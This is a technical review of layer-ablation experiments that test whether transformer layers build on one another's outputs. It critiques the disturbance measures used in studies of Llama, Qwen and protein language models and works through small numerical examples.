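# Layer ablation as evidence that transformer layers reuse each other's information

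## Transformer layers and what it means to reuse information

In layer ablation, a researcher removes or replaces the output of one layer of a trained neural network, runs the network again and measures what changes. Most of today's large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share a design but have different learned weights. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers. Each layer adds its output to a running state, and every later layer takes that state as its input. If removing an early layer strongly changes what a later layer adds, the later layer may have been using the early layer's results. Whether it was depends on how the layers connect and on what "using" means.

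### How a layer updates the residual stream

A transformer language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, and each layer then revises the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

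Let h_l stand for the stream as it enters layer l, so that h_0 is the embedding. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a study of the Llama and Qwen model families, write the layer in four lines:

```
a_l     = Attention_l(Norm(h_l))
ĥ_l     = h_l + a_l
m_l     = MLP_l(Norm(ĥ_l))
h_(l+1) = ĥ_l + m_l
```

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Norm rescales the vector before each part's computation, which is why the design is called "pre-normalisation". The MLP's input includes what the same layer's attention has just added.

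The contribution of layer l is the sum of its two additions, c_l = a_l + m_l, which equals h_(l+1) − h_l. Applying this from the bottom of the stack upwards gives

```
h_l = h_0 + c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(l−1)
```

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, in a standard pre-normalisation model, the residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers. Layer 20, for example, receives nothing directly from layer 3. It receives one vector per position, a sum that includes layer 3's output but has no label showing which part came from layer 3.

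A later layer can still respond to part of the total because its weights are more sensitive to some directions in the vector space than to others. If layer 3 writes (adds its output to the stream) along a direction that few other layers use, a later layer can read (take as input) layer 3's output with little else mixed in. *Talking Heads* describes such a case in two language models, where some components write features into low-dimensional subspaces of the stream and later layers read them. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in its subspace until another layer cancels it.

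Normalisation complicates this, because removing a layer can change the values later layers receive even in entries that the layer never wrote to. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Suppose the stream has only two entries and is (3, 4), that layer s wrote only the 3, and that the learned constants are all 1. The root mean square is 3.54, so later layers receive (0.85, 1.13). Without layer s the stream is (0, 4), the root mean square drops to 2.83, and later layers receive (0, 1.41). The second entry is now a quarter larger, so a later layer that responds only to that entry will compute something different.

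Researchers often ignore this. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the remaining scale factor as a simple reweighting of the contributions, which is a reasonable approximation for a single run. But an ablation compares two runs, and the factor differs between them. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes a more general point. The sum above holds in every run, but each term in it is a non-linear function of the terms before it. Subtracting c_s at layer s therefore changes all the later contributions too, so the stream that arrives at layer l is generally not h_l − c_s. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as having "a deeply linear structure", but the note argues that it is linear only in contributions that the model has already computed, which is the more accurate description for ablation.

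### From one token position to a later one

The attention part of a layer consists of several units, called heads, which work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the normalised stream at every position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to get weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values, transforms the result and adds it to the stream at the current position. In this kind of language model, no information flows from a later token to an earlier one. Since the MLP and the normalisation each work within a single position, a change at one token can affect another only through attention.

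A source layer s can therefore influence a reader layer l across positions through keys, values and queries. What s wrote at an earlier token enters that token's key, which governs how much attention the token draws, and its value, which governs what gets copied. What s wrote at the later token enters that token's query. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses only the weights of seven models to chart all three routes between pairs of attention heads, along with the connections to and from MLP neurons. Such a map shows which channels the weights permit, but not which ones carry information on a given prompt, as a claim of reuse requires.

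### Three claims behind one word

In an idealised account, a model might complete the prompt "a=1+4, c=a+2, c=" with the correct answer, 7, as follows. At the token "4", where the first sum is complete, an early layer s adds a vector that encodes 5. At the token "2", a later layer l attends to the "4", copies the encoded 5, adds 2 and writes a vector that encodes 7. A layer near the top then moves the 7 to the last position, where the model turns it into a prediction.

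If this account is right, c_l depends on c_s, meaning that changing c_s changes c_l. Dependence is the weakest claim one can make about the pair, because it holds whatever the reason c_l changes. Layer s could write the same fixed vector on every prompt, whether the sum came to 5 or to 15, and c_l would still depend on c_s, because removing that vector rescales everything else in the stream. This happened in the two-entry example above.

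Reuse here also requires the computation in layer l to depend on input-specific content that layer s wrote. In the example, that content is the 5. If layer s had written a 4 instead, with all else equal, layer l should have produced a 6. A fixed vector cannot create this dependence because it contains no information specific to the prompt.

A further claim is that the reuse helps the model do its task. A different reader layer might pick up the 5 and raise the probability of "5" as the final answer. That layer reuses what layer s wrote, since it would respond differently to different content, but it makes the model worse at the sum. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* draws the corresponding distinction for single connections in a one-layer transformer: a connection's effectiveness is how much it moves the model's output, and its helpfulness is how much the model's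 error rises without it. One connection in that model raises the probability of "utions" after the token "IN". That sequence never occurs in the training text, so the connection can only move the output in the wrong direction. This connection runs from an input token to the output, but the same distinction applies to connections between layers.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that a real model can follow the idealised account. The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23. It answered every test problem of up to five steps correctly, 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. To find out what the model stored along the way, they used activation patching, which replaces internal states on one prompt with states from another. They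 changed the numbers in "a=4+6, d=a+5", where d is 15, to either "a=4+1, d=a+10", which leaves d at 15, or "a=4+1, d=a+4", which makes it 9. Patching states just after the second step had little effect on the final answer when d stayed the same, but a marked effect when d changed. The states in that region evidently carried forward the value of d rather than the particular numbers that produced it.

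Another of their tests limited how far back attention could reach. Each step took six tokens. With a six-token window, the model could no longer solve the problems at all, but accuracy recovered quickly once the window included the previous step's result.

This is good evidence that later computation used an intermediate result. It doesn't show that one particular layer reused another's output, because the patches replaced the whole stream across blocks of two layers and two tokens, which mixes the contributions of everything below. The finding also depended on the order of the equations in the training data. When Lin and colleagues shuffled that order, the model used a shortcut of chaining the numbers together, which works for additions but fails when a variable is subtracted. The same shortcut works on the prompt above, so a correct answer is not evidence of reuse, since the model can add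 1 + 4 + 2 to get 7 without ever forming the intermediate 5.

A probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states) can find an intermediate result in the stream at a token where no later layer uses it, so finding the result does not show that it is reused. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", in which the model must recall a country that the text never names. From layer 12 onwards, a probe identified the country at the last token of the prompt with an accuracy between 0.92 and 1.00. However, replacing the entire state at that token did not change the answer. The country did affect the answer, but at an earlier token.

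### Direct and indirect effects

A layer can depend on an earlier layer directly or indirectly. Suppose layers s, k and l come in a row. Layer s influences l directly because the stream carries c_s past layer k unchanged. It also influences l indirectly, through k, because layer k reads a stream that contains c_s and writes something that depends on it. Removing s therefore affects l through both routes at once.

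Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, supplies the general definitions, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, carry them over to transformers. Applied to the three layers, they come out as follows:

- The total effect of s on l is the change in c_l when c_s changes and layer k recomputes its output on the altered stream.
- The direct effect is the change in c_l when c_s changes but c_k stays at the value it had in the normal run.
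- The indirect effect is the change in c_l when c_s stays as it was but c_k takes the value it would have had after the intervention on s.

McGrath and colleagues measure effects on the model's final output, so a component has a direct effect only at its own token position. If we instead measure effects on a reader layer l, what s wrote at the "4" can directly affect what l computes at the "2", because l's own attention is part of the layer.

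In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in a transformer, which is nonlinear, they need not. In a simplified example without normalisation, the stream is a single number and the embedding is 0. Layer s adds 1. Layer k adds a copy of what it receives, so it also adds 1. Layer l receives 2 and adds its square, so c_l is 4. If s is removed, k receives 0 and adds 0, and c_l falls to 0, a total effect of 4. If the 1 from s is removed but k still adds 1, l receives 1 and adds 1, so the direct effect is 3. If s still adds 1 but k's addition is set to 0, l again adds 1, so the indirect effect is also 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to 6, while the total effect is 4.

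The total and direct effects can also have opposite signs. Pearl's standard example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves make thrombosis more likely, so its total effect on a population can be small or even reversed while its direct effect is real. Similarly, in a transformer, s can have a small total effect on l but a large direct one.

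To say that layer l uses the output of layer s is to say that it does so directly. If s influences l entirely through an intermediate layer k, then l is using the output of k.

### The inference from ablation to reuse

This report examines the argument that if removing layer s greatly changes c_l, the contribution of layer l, then l reuses what s wrote. Researchers usually divide the change in c_l by the normal size of c_l. They take a large value as a sign that l builds on s and a small value as a sign that it does not.

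Csordás and colleagues treat large changes after ablation as evidence that layers reuse each other's information, and small changes as evidence that they don't. They write cautiously that the layers in the first half of their main model are "potentially building on each other's output". They are more definite about a variant of the experiment that aims at direct effects, where high values "indicate layers that build on each other's features". The changes were small in the second half of the layers, and they conclude that these layers are not computing reusable subresults.

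The measurement establishes dependence, but showing reuse also requires ruling out that the change came from a shift in scale, a fixed signal, or a stream so unlike any normal one that the reader layer malfunctions. Concluding from a small value that there is no reuse requires assuming that no other layer supplies the same information. Either conclusion may still be right, but a large or small value is not enough to establish it without further checks.

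A transformer has no loop across its layers, so its depth limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it produces a token. If later layers build on the results of earlier ones, a deeper model can work through longer chains of reasoning internally. If they do not, much of the depth may go into small refinements of a nearly settled prediction, which Csordás and colleagues say "seems wasteful". A lack of reuse would also help explain why models do better when they write out their intermediate steps, since the text then carries results from one step to the next. The question also matters for attempts to have models reason in the residual stream by running the same layers several times. Merin reports that one such looped model, Ouro-1.4B, scores 6.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with one loop and 23% with four, but observes that accuracy alone cannot show whether the model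 computes intermediate values.

Other researchers have since extended the test. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies it to more models and datasets to measure how much of their depth the models use, and *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applies it to models that gain layers during training. A low score on a measure of effective depth may not mean that layers go unused. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) use a different measure, based on how quickly the stream's states grow dissimilar from layer to layer. Fifteen of their sixteen models scored below the value that layers with entirely unrelated updates would produce. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to layers that write in similar directions, and do not treat it as evidence of unused depth.

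## Skipping a layer and measuring the change in later layers

Several groups have adopted the ablation experiment that Csordás and colleagues set out in 2025, with small changes that affect what the numbers mean.

### The procedure

Csordás and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the stream h_l as it enters each layer. This gives the normal contribution c_l of every layer.
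2. Pick a source layer s and run the same prompt again, passing the input of layer s on unchanged as its output. All layers above s run as usual on the altered stream. Record the new contributions, c′_l.
3. For every reader layer l above s, and at every token position, divide the size of the change by the size of the normal contribution. The result is the disturbance, D(s,l) = ‖c_l − c′_l‖ / ‖c_l‖.
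4. Keep the largest value of D(s,l) over all positions and all prompts.
5. Repeat this for every source layer and plot the values as a matrix, with source layers along one side and reader layers along the other.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If a reader layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 1) when layer s is skipped, the change is (0, 3) and the disturbance is 3/5, or 0.6. A model with 64 layers has 2,016 source-reader pairs.

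Every layer above the skipped layer s recomputes its output, so the change measured at a later layer l is a propagated disturbance, which includes any effects that the layers between s and l pass on. Csordás and colleagues also measured a local disturbance by removing layer s's contribution from the input of one later layer at a time.

They chose the maximum because a model may need some of its later layers only for rare problems that require deep computation, and an average over ordinary tokens would hide this. In the same runs, they also measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A layer can affect the prediction even if no later layer responds to it, because the final output step uses the whole stream.

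### Skipping a layer for earlier tokens only

Skipping a layer at every position affects later layers both at the same token and at later tokens. To isolate the effect on later tokens, Csordás and colleagues pick a random position t, skip layer s only at positions up to t, and measure D(s,l) only at positions after t.

At those later positions, layer s runs normally and adds exactly what it added in the clean run, because nothing below it has changed. The difference can reach these positions only when a layer above s attends from a later token to an earlier one whose keys and values have changed. The difference then becomes part of the residual stream at the later token, where every higher layer can respond to it. A reader layer can therefore have a large disturbance even if its own attention moved no information from the altered tokens.

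In the idealised account of "a=1+4, c=a+2, c=", skipping the early layer that computes the 5, for tokens up to the "4", would change any later layer that uses the 5 at the "2". But if a layer only refines the prediction of the token after the "4", skipping it would have no effect on later tokens.

Skipping a layer at earlier tokens can affect later tokens only through the attention layers above it. Skipping the top layer therefore has no effect on later tokens, and the layers just beneath it have few attention layers above them, so some decline towards the top of the model follows from the architecture. This can't account for a drop that begins halfway up a deep model, where dozens of attention layers remain.

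### Weak influence from the second half of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B with 10 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They chose math because earlier studies had found that models tolerate missing layers on most tasks but much less well on math, so layers should be most likely to build on each other there.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed the later layers' contributions, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. When a layer was skipped only for earlier tokens, layers in the second half had hardly any effect on later tokens, apart from a few at the very top. But the second-half layers were about as important as the early ones for the output at the current token. The results are heatmaps without summary numbers, so the contrast between the halves is judged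 by eye.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mostly refines the prediction of the next token, with each layer making an important but largely independent adjustment. They checked this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the stream at an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The intermediate prediction began to approach the final one at about the depth where the influence on later tokens faded. At a similar depth, the layers' contributions became much smaller relative to the stream, so skipping one of these layers is also a smaller perturbation, which matters when comparing the two halves.

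If models solve harder problems by composing more intermediate results, harder problems should draw on deeper layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues reduced each matrix to one number, the depth score. For each source layer l they averaged its effects on all later layers at later tokens, which gives an importance e_l, and then computed the average layer number weighted by importance:

```
d = (Σ l · e_l) / (Σ e_l)
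```

Three layers with importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a depth score of 1.5. The researchers applied the score to MATH, which contains competition problems graded by difficulty, and to MQuAKE, which contains questions that require a known number of factual steps. With 20 random examples at each level, they found no sign that the score rose with difficulty or the number of steps.

This is evidence that the models do not handle harder problems by moving the work to higher layers. The depth score would not reflect other changes. It would stay at 1.5 if every layer's importance doubled on hard problems, or if the same layers did different work. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models do not handle harder problems by building on their own earlier results, though they acknowledge that they have not explained how the models do solve them.

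The skipping results suggest that late layers build little on one another. Csordás and colleagues also conclude that in the second half the models do not build further on representations from earlier layers, which is broader than these results support. A small D(s,l) for a late source layer s means that the layers above it change little when it is skipped. Whether late layers depend on early ones is measured by the entries where s is in the first half and l is in the second. Csordás and colleagues describe the second half as refining the prediction using information already in the stream, and earlier layers must have put most of that information there.

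The pattern held in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in an instruction-tuned version of the 70B model, and more weakly in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers also seemed to work independently of each other across tokens. Integration across tokens began only around layer 40, and a single layer appeared to collect most of the information from earlier positions. Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more of their depth for later steps of a calculation. This result comes from a different test, on four examples, in which the researchers replaced the residual stream at one token with an average and observed the effect on the answer. It suggests that training influences how much depth a transformer uses.

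A layer that has little influence on later layers can still strongly influence the answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on shallow layers, whereas accuracy on reasoning tasks depends heavily on deeper ones, though these results vary with the task, the metric and the model. Late layers may therefore determine whether an answer is right even if they only refine the model's prediction.

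### Middle layers and relational structure in Qwen3-8B

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, use the same kind of measurement to support a positive claim about reuse. They argue that the middle layers of a model turn information about individual tokens into "reusable relational structure", on which later layers then draw. Their main model is Qwen3-8B-Base, and they intervene on its layers in four ways:

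- In full ablation, they skip the source layer both while the model processes the prompt and while it generates the answer.
- In prefill-only ablation, they skip it only while the model processes the prompt, then let it run normally during generation.
- In circuit localisation, they subtract the source layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recompute only that layer.
- In future-position circuit localisation, they do the same subtraction but measure the change only at later, generated tokens.

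Prefill-only ablation resembles the future-token experiment by Csordás and colleagues, except that the boundary is always the end of the prompt. The ablation can affect the generated tokens only through the keys and values the model stored while reading the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues drew 10 questions at random from the GSM8K test set and let the model answer each in up to 2,048 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. They report these details for collecting activations and don't give a separate number of questions for the layer interventions. They also average over positions, whereas Csordás and colleagues take the maximum. For the subtraction experiments, they compute D(s,l) at each position and average the results. For the two skipping experiments, their appendix describes averaging the contribution vectors over the whole sequence before comparing them. With this formula,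 changes in opposite directions at different tokens cancel, so a reader layer's contribution could change a great deal at every token and still receive a disturbance near zero.

Fully ablating a layer during text generation may lead the model to choose different words, so the later layers then process a different answer. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether they fed the ablated model the words from the normal run. If they did not, part of the measured disturbance comes from the change in text. Anyone repeating the experiment can avoid this ambiguity by using the same tokens in both runs.

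Across the four interventions, the largest disturbances tended to come from middle layers. Zhang and colleagues report the same broad pattern in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B-IT, although the sensitive region was narrow in Qwen3-4B, wider in Qwen3-14B and irregular in Gemma. They describe the strongest effects as coming from internal layers rather than the outermost ones, which is a looser claim than saying they come from the middle. Like Csordás and colleagues, they find that the last layers have weak effects. They put less weight on the first layers than Csordás and colleagues do, which may be partly because the two groups summarise over tokens differently.

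The claim about relational structure comes from separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues built word sequences in abstract patterns such as ABBA, using two vocabularies that share no words, so "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share a pattern. They used six patterns, with 20 sequences per pattern in each vocabulary. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the pattern from the layer's contribution in one vocabulary and tested it in the other. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, where similar classifiers for the last visible word did comparatively poorly. In those layers, the model's states for the two vocabularies were also more alike, and its states on GSM8K varied along fewer dimensions.

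This is reasonable evidence that middle layers write something about the pattern that does not depend on the particular words, because a classifier that had only learned the words of one vocabulary would fail on the other. It does not show that later layers use the pattern. The classifiers used artificial word sequences while the interventions used mathematics problems, and the only link between the two sets of results is that they appear at similar depths. No experiment changed the pattern in a middle layer's contribution and checked whether a later layer's output changed to match, so the later layers could have been responding to anything else the middle layers wrote.

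The layer experiments also lack a control perturbation. Zhang and colleagues compare middle layers with other layers, but they do not report, in the main text or appendices, what happens when a random vector of the same length replaces or disturbs a layer's contribution. The random comparison in their abstract concerns attention heads. They ranked the heads by whether pairs of them carried information jointly ("composition") or in duplicate ("preservation"), judging by how the size of each head's output varied during generation. Removing the most composition-oriented heads first reduced accuracy on GSM8K fastest, removing heads at random had a moderate effect, and removing preservation-oriented heads first had the weakest effect. This supports the ranking of heads, but it does not show how much of the layer-level D(s,l) would have appeared with any disturbance of similar size.

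The limits that Zhang and colleagues list include their focus on mathematical and symbolic tasks and their analysis of heads only in pairs. They also say that their interventions support the functional importance of the middle layers but don't fully specify the algorithm these layers implement. Supporting a claim of reuse requires knowing part of that algorithm, namely what the reader layer takes from the source.

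### The same measurement in other models

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* repeats the future-token experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, to write out long chains of reasoning. At every size, layers in the second half had much less influence on later layers and on the output than layers in the first half. Neither longer written reasoning nor harder problems made the models use more of their layers per token. The problems ranged from everyday sentence completion to the AIME24 mathematics contest.

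The heatmaps directly support the first of these findings. The numerical comparisons of effective depth use other measures, such as the layer at which the logit lens comes close to the final prediction, or the layer at which contributions start to point in the same direction as the stream. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, three such measures place the end of the effective part at layers 46, 57 and 59 of 64. For the smallest DeepSeek-trained model, one of the logit-lens measures gives layer 20 on sentence completion, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24. The paper describes its metrics as somewhat unstable, so its finding that models use a constant share of their depth is less secure than its finding that late layers have little influence.

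Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, applied the experiment to protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text. They tested 26 models from seven families on 40 random proteins from the UniRef50 database. Most of these models fill in masked positions and can attend in both directions, so they have no obvious equivalent of "future" tokens. The researchers masked 15% of each sequence, skipped a layer at a random selection of masked and unmasked positions, and measured the effect on the masked positions where they had not skipped it. As in the original experiment, the effect can reach those positions only through attention.

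In most model families, skipping early or middle layers changed later computation more than skipping late ones. In ESM2, a family of masked models, this contrast was visible at 35 million parameters and grew with scale. In the 15-billion-parameter version, many layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. ProGen3, which activates only part of its network for each token, showed the same pattern, but the contrast did not grow with scale.

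ESM3 was the exception, since skipping layers in its first half changed later computation relatively little, and the strongest effects came from layers in the middle and beyond. ESM3 accepts a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence. When Siji and colleagues gave it the same proteins in each form, its internal states were very similar across roughly the first 60% of layers and then diverged. They suggest that the early layers convert the two kinds of input into a common form and that the main computation comes afterward. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by intervention, and it concerns only the one publicly available size of ESM3. DPLM2, another model family that handles both sequence and structure, did not have this profile.

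The exception also affects how to read low values elsewhere. Siji and colleagues interpret weak effects in late layers as refinement of the prediction. But all five families that can attend in both directions also had a region of weak effects among their early layers, where refinement of a nearly settled prediction is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that these early layers may develop features that have little effect across positions until a later stage. They therefore explain low D(s,l) differently in early and late layers, and we cannot tell from D(s,l) alone which explanation is correct.

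### How the maximum, the plot range and the sample affect the result

Because each value in the matrix is a maximum over token positions, one token can set the value for a pair of layers. Suppose ten prompts contain 1,500 token positions, and D(s,l) is 0.05 at 1,499 of them and 0.9 at the last. The matrix displays 0.9, although the average is 0.051. Csordás and colleagues encountered this problem when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic and computed the matrix over 20 examples. Fine-tuning seemed to have made the later layers considerably more important. When they examined individual examples with other methods, they found the change only at the last one or two tokens before the answer, and judged it superficial.

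A maximum can also only stay the same or grow as the sample gets larger, so matrices from samples of different sizes are hard to compare. If D(s,l) exceeds 0.5 at one token in a thousand, and tokens are independent, a single prompt of 150 tokens has a 14% chance of containing such a token and ten prompts have a 78% chance. Tokens in real text are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Taking the maximum over more choices also gives more opportunities for a high value. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* takes it over examples, positions and several choices of the boundary between earlier and later tokens. Siji and colleagues take it over four random selections of positions per protein and do not control for protein length.

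Dividing by the size of the reader layer's normal contribution adds to the problem, because the same absolute change gives a higher D(s,l) where the reader normally adds little. Taking the maximum then favours tokens at which the reader layer was nearly inactive. This too is an inference from the formula, and a researcher can check it by recording ‖c_l‖ at the token that set each maximum.

These properties weaken the evidence from large values more than from small ones. A maximum of 0.1 means that no token in the sample had a larger disturbance, so using a maximum strengthens the finding that late layers have little influence on each other. A large maximum shows only that the reader layer changed substantially at one or more tokens. An average has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a mechanism that operates on a few tokens.

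Csordás and colleagues limit the colour range of their plots to values between 0 and 1, but D(s,l) has no upper limit. It equals 1 if the reader layer stops adding anything, and also if it adds twice its normal contribution. It is 1.41 if the reader adds a vector of normal length at right angles to the usual one, and 2 if the usual vector is reversed. By the triangle inequality, a value of 5 means that the reader's new contribution is at least four times its normal length, which looks more like a malfunction than the loss of an input. All of these cases have the same colour on a plot that stops at 1. The clipping doesn't affect the finding about weak late layers, but it removes information about the early layers, where the researchers suggest reuse occurs, so anyone running the experiment should keep the unclipped values.

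Ten problems is also a small sample for a procedure meant to catch rare uses of a layer. If a mechanism operates on one problem in twenty, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of missing it. Low values for late layers are therefore good evidence of what commonly happens on such problems, but weaker evidence that nothing else ever happens. Csordás and colleagues don't report uncertainty intervals for their matrices.

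*Accordion* (2026), a study of models that run some of their layers repeatedly, offers a better example. It reports how removing layers affects the model's prediction error, with 95% intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws documents from the sample and recomputes the effect each time. The bootstrap works for averages but poorly for a maximum, because no redrawn sample can contain a value above the largest one observed, and with ten prompts about 65% of redrawn samples include the prompt that produced that value. To get usable intervals for D(s,l), a researcher can take the maximum or a high percentile within each prompt and then average over enough prompts for the average to be stable.

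## Separating direct use from effects passed on by intermediate layers

Ablating a layer can affect a later layer both directly and through the layers in between, so a change in the later layer does not show which layer used the ablated layer's output. For example, the effect of ablating layer 10 can reach layer 20 directly or through any combination of the nine layers between them. That gives 2^9 = 512 routes, only one of which is direct. To find out whether layer 20 itself uses layer 10's output, the researcher has to block the other 511 routes.

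### Subtracting the source from one layer's input

Csordás and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both do this by changing what the reader layer receives and leaving the rest of the model alone:

1. Run the model normally on a prompt and record h_l and c_l for every layer.
2. Choose a source layer s and a reader layer l, and subtract c_s from the stream entering l, which gives h_l − c_s.
3. Recompute layer l alone on this input and record its new contribution.
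4. Compute D(s,l) as in the skipping experiment. The result is the local disturbance.
5. Go back to the normal stream before testing the next reader layer.

Subtracting c_s leaves every other term in the stream at its normal value, including what the layers between s and l added. The change in c_l is therefore the direct effect of s on l. If the researcher stores the results of the normal run, subtracting and skipping each take 2,016 single-layer computations per prompt in a 64-layer model, about as much as 32 full runs.

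In the original paper, Csordás and colleagues describe the operation as removing the layer's contribution, c_s, but they print it as h_l − h_s, where h_s is the whole stream entering layer s. Implemented as printed, the formula removes the embedding and everything added by layers before s, and keeps c_s. Suppose the embedding is 1 and layers 0, 1 and 2 add 2, 5 and 4, so that layer 3 receives 12. Removing layer 1's contribution leaves 7, but subtracting h_1, which is 3, leaves 9, the sum of what layers 1 and 2 added.

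Zhang and colleagues subtract h_(s+1) − h_s, which is c_s. The formula in the earlier paper is probably a notation error, because the paper's description of the test and interpretation of the results both fit c_s. Csordás and colleagues have released their code, so a researcher reproducing their matrices can check which vector it subtracts.

### A relay and an eraser

In the next two examples, layer k lies between layers s and l. Layers s and k write the single numbers x_s and x_k to the stream, and there is no normalisation.

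In the first example, layer s writes 1, layer k copies it, and layer l outputs x_k and ignores x_s, so l normally outputs 1. Skipping s leaves k with nothing to copy, so k writes 0, l outputs 0, and the propagated disturbance is 1. Subtracting x_s from the input of l alone leaves x_k at 1, so l still outputs 1 and the local disturbance is 0. Zero is the correct value for direct use, because l depends on s only through k.

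In the second example, layer k erases what layer s writes. Layer s again writes 1, but k writes −x_s, and l outputs 1 + x_s + x_k, which is normally 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Skipping s makes k write 0, so l still outputs 1 and the propagated disturbance is 0. Subtracting x_s from the input of l alone leaves the −1 from k in the stream, so l outputs 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the local disturbance is 1.

| | Normal output of l | Output with s skipped | Output with x_s subtracted at l | Propagated disturbance | Local disturbance |
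|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eraser | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the eraser k in place, l outputs 1 whatever s writes. If s wrote 5, for example, k would write −5. Nothing specific to the input gets from s to l, so l does not reuse what s wrote. The local disturbance is high only because the subtraction removes s's output but leaves k's canceling output, a combination the model never produces on its own. The local test isolates the direct connection from s to l, but it can give l an inconsistent input. Skipping s avoids this inconsistency because all the later layers respond to the missing contribution, but it can create other unnatural states.

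Erasure seems to be common in real models. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the stream entering that layer, which is negative when the layer writes against the direction of what is already there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a stretch, and largely negative for the rest of the first half, before turning positive again around the middle of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that middle layers in Qwen3-8B wrote at right angles to the stream or against it more than the outer layers did. The eraser problem could therefore affect the same depths where both groups found strong effects. These similarities are only suggestive, because they compare a contribution with the whole stream and do not show which earlier layer's output it cancels.

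To test for a suspected relay or eraser, a researcher can also update one intermediate layer. In the relay example, we leave x_s in place and set x_k to 0, the value k would write without s. The output of l falls from 1 to 0, so k carries the effect. In the eraser example, we subtract x_s and also set x_k to 0. The output of l returns to 1, so the high local value came from the leftover erasure. A 64-layer model has 41,664 combinations of a source, an intermediate layer and a reader, so this test is more practical for a few pairs of interest than for the full matrix.

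Normalisation can also produce a local disturbance when there is no direct use. Suppose the relay example includes RMSNorm, with x_s and x_k as the only two entries. Layer l normally receives (1, 1), whose root mean square is 1. Subtracting x_s leaves (0, 1), whose root mean square is 0.71, so the second entry becomes 1.41 after normalisation. Layer l now outputs 1.41 and the local disturbance is 0.41, even though l does not use x_s. Holding the scale factor at its normal value brings the disturbance back to 0. Comparing the two results shows how much of the measured disturbance comes from rescaling.

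### Direct connections in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues applied the local test to Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems. When they measured effects on later tokens only, the matrix had sparse bright spots, each marking a pair of layers with a strong direct connection. The paired layers were not always close together. The group interprets these spots as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens.

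In the skipping experiment, by contrast, layers throughout the first half of the model strongly affected later ones. The difference suggests that much of the early layers' broad influence reaches later layers through the layers in between. Csordás and colleagues do not report what share of the effect is direct.

Many weak direct connections can add up to a propagated effect that does not fade with distance, even if no layer acts as a special relay. If every layer adds a tenth of the stream it receives, again without normalisation, skipping one layer makes the stream 9% smaller at every later layer, so the propagated disturbance is 0.09 at any distance. The local disturbance is also 0.09 for the next layer, but it is only 0.015 twenty layers above the source, because the stream has grown and the source's contribution is a smaller part of it.

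Leftover erasures could account for some of the strong local effects that Zhang and colleagues found for middle layers. Their test on generated tokens also measures something different from the future-token test of Csordás and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues describe removing the source's contribution at the generated tokens themselves. A reader layer can then change because of what is missing at its own token, so a high value does not show that information moved from an earlier token to a later one.

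The local test also revealed a single layer in Qwen 3 32B that appears to collect most of the information from earlier positions. Csordás and colleagues describe this layer as composing features from many previous layers. But if this layer normally contributes little, that could also explain why its disturbance is high for almost every source layer.

### The comparison with induction heads

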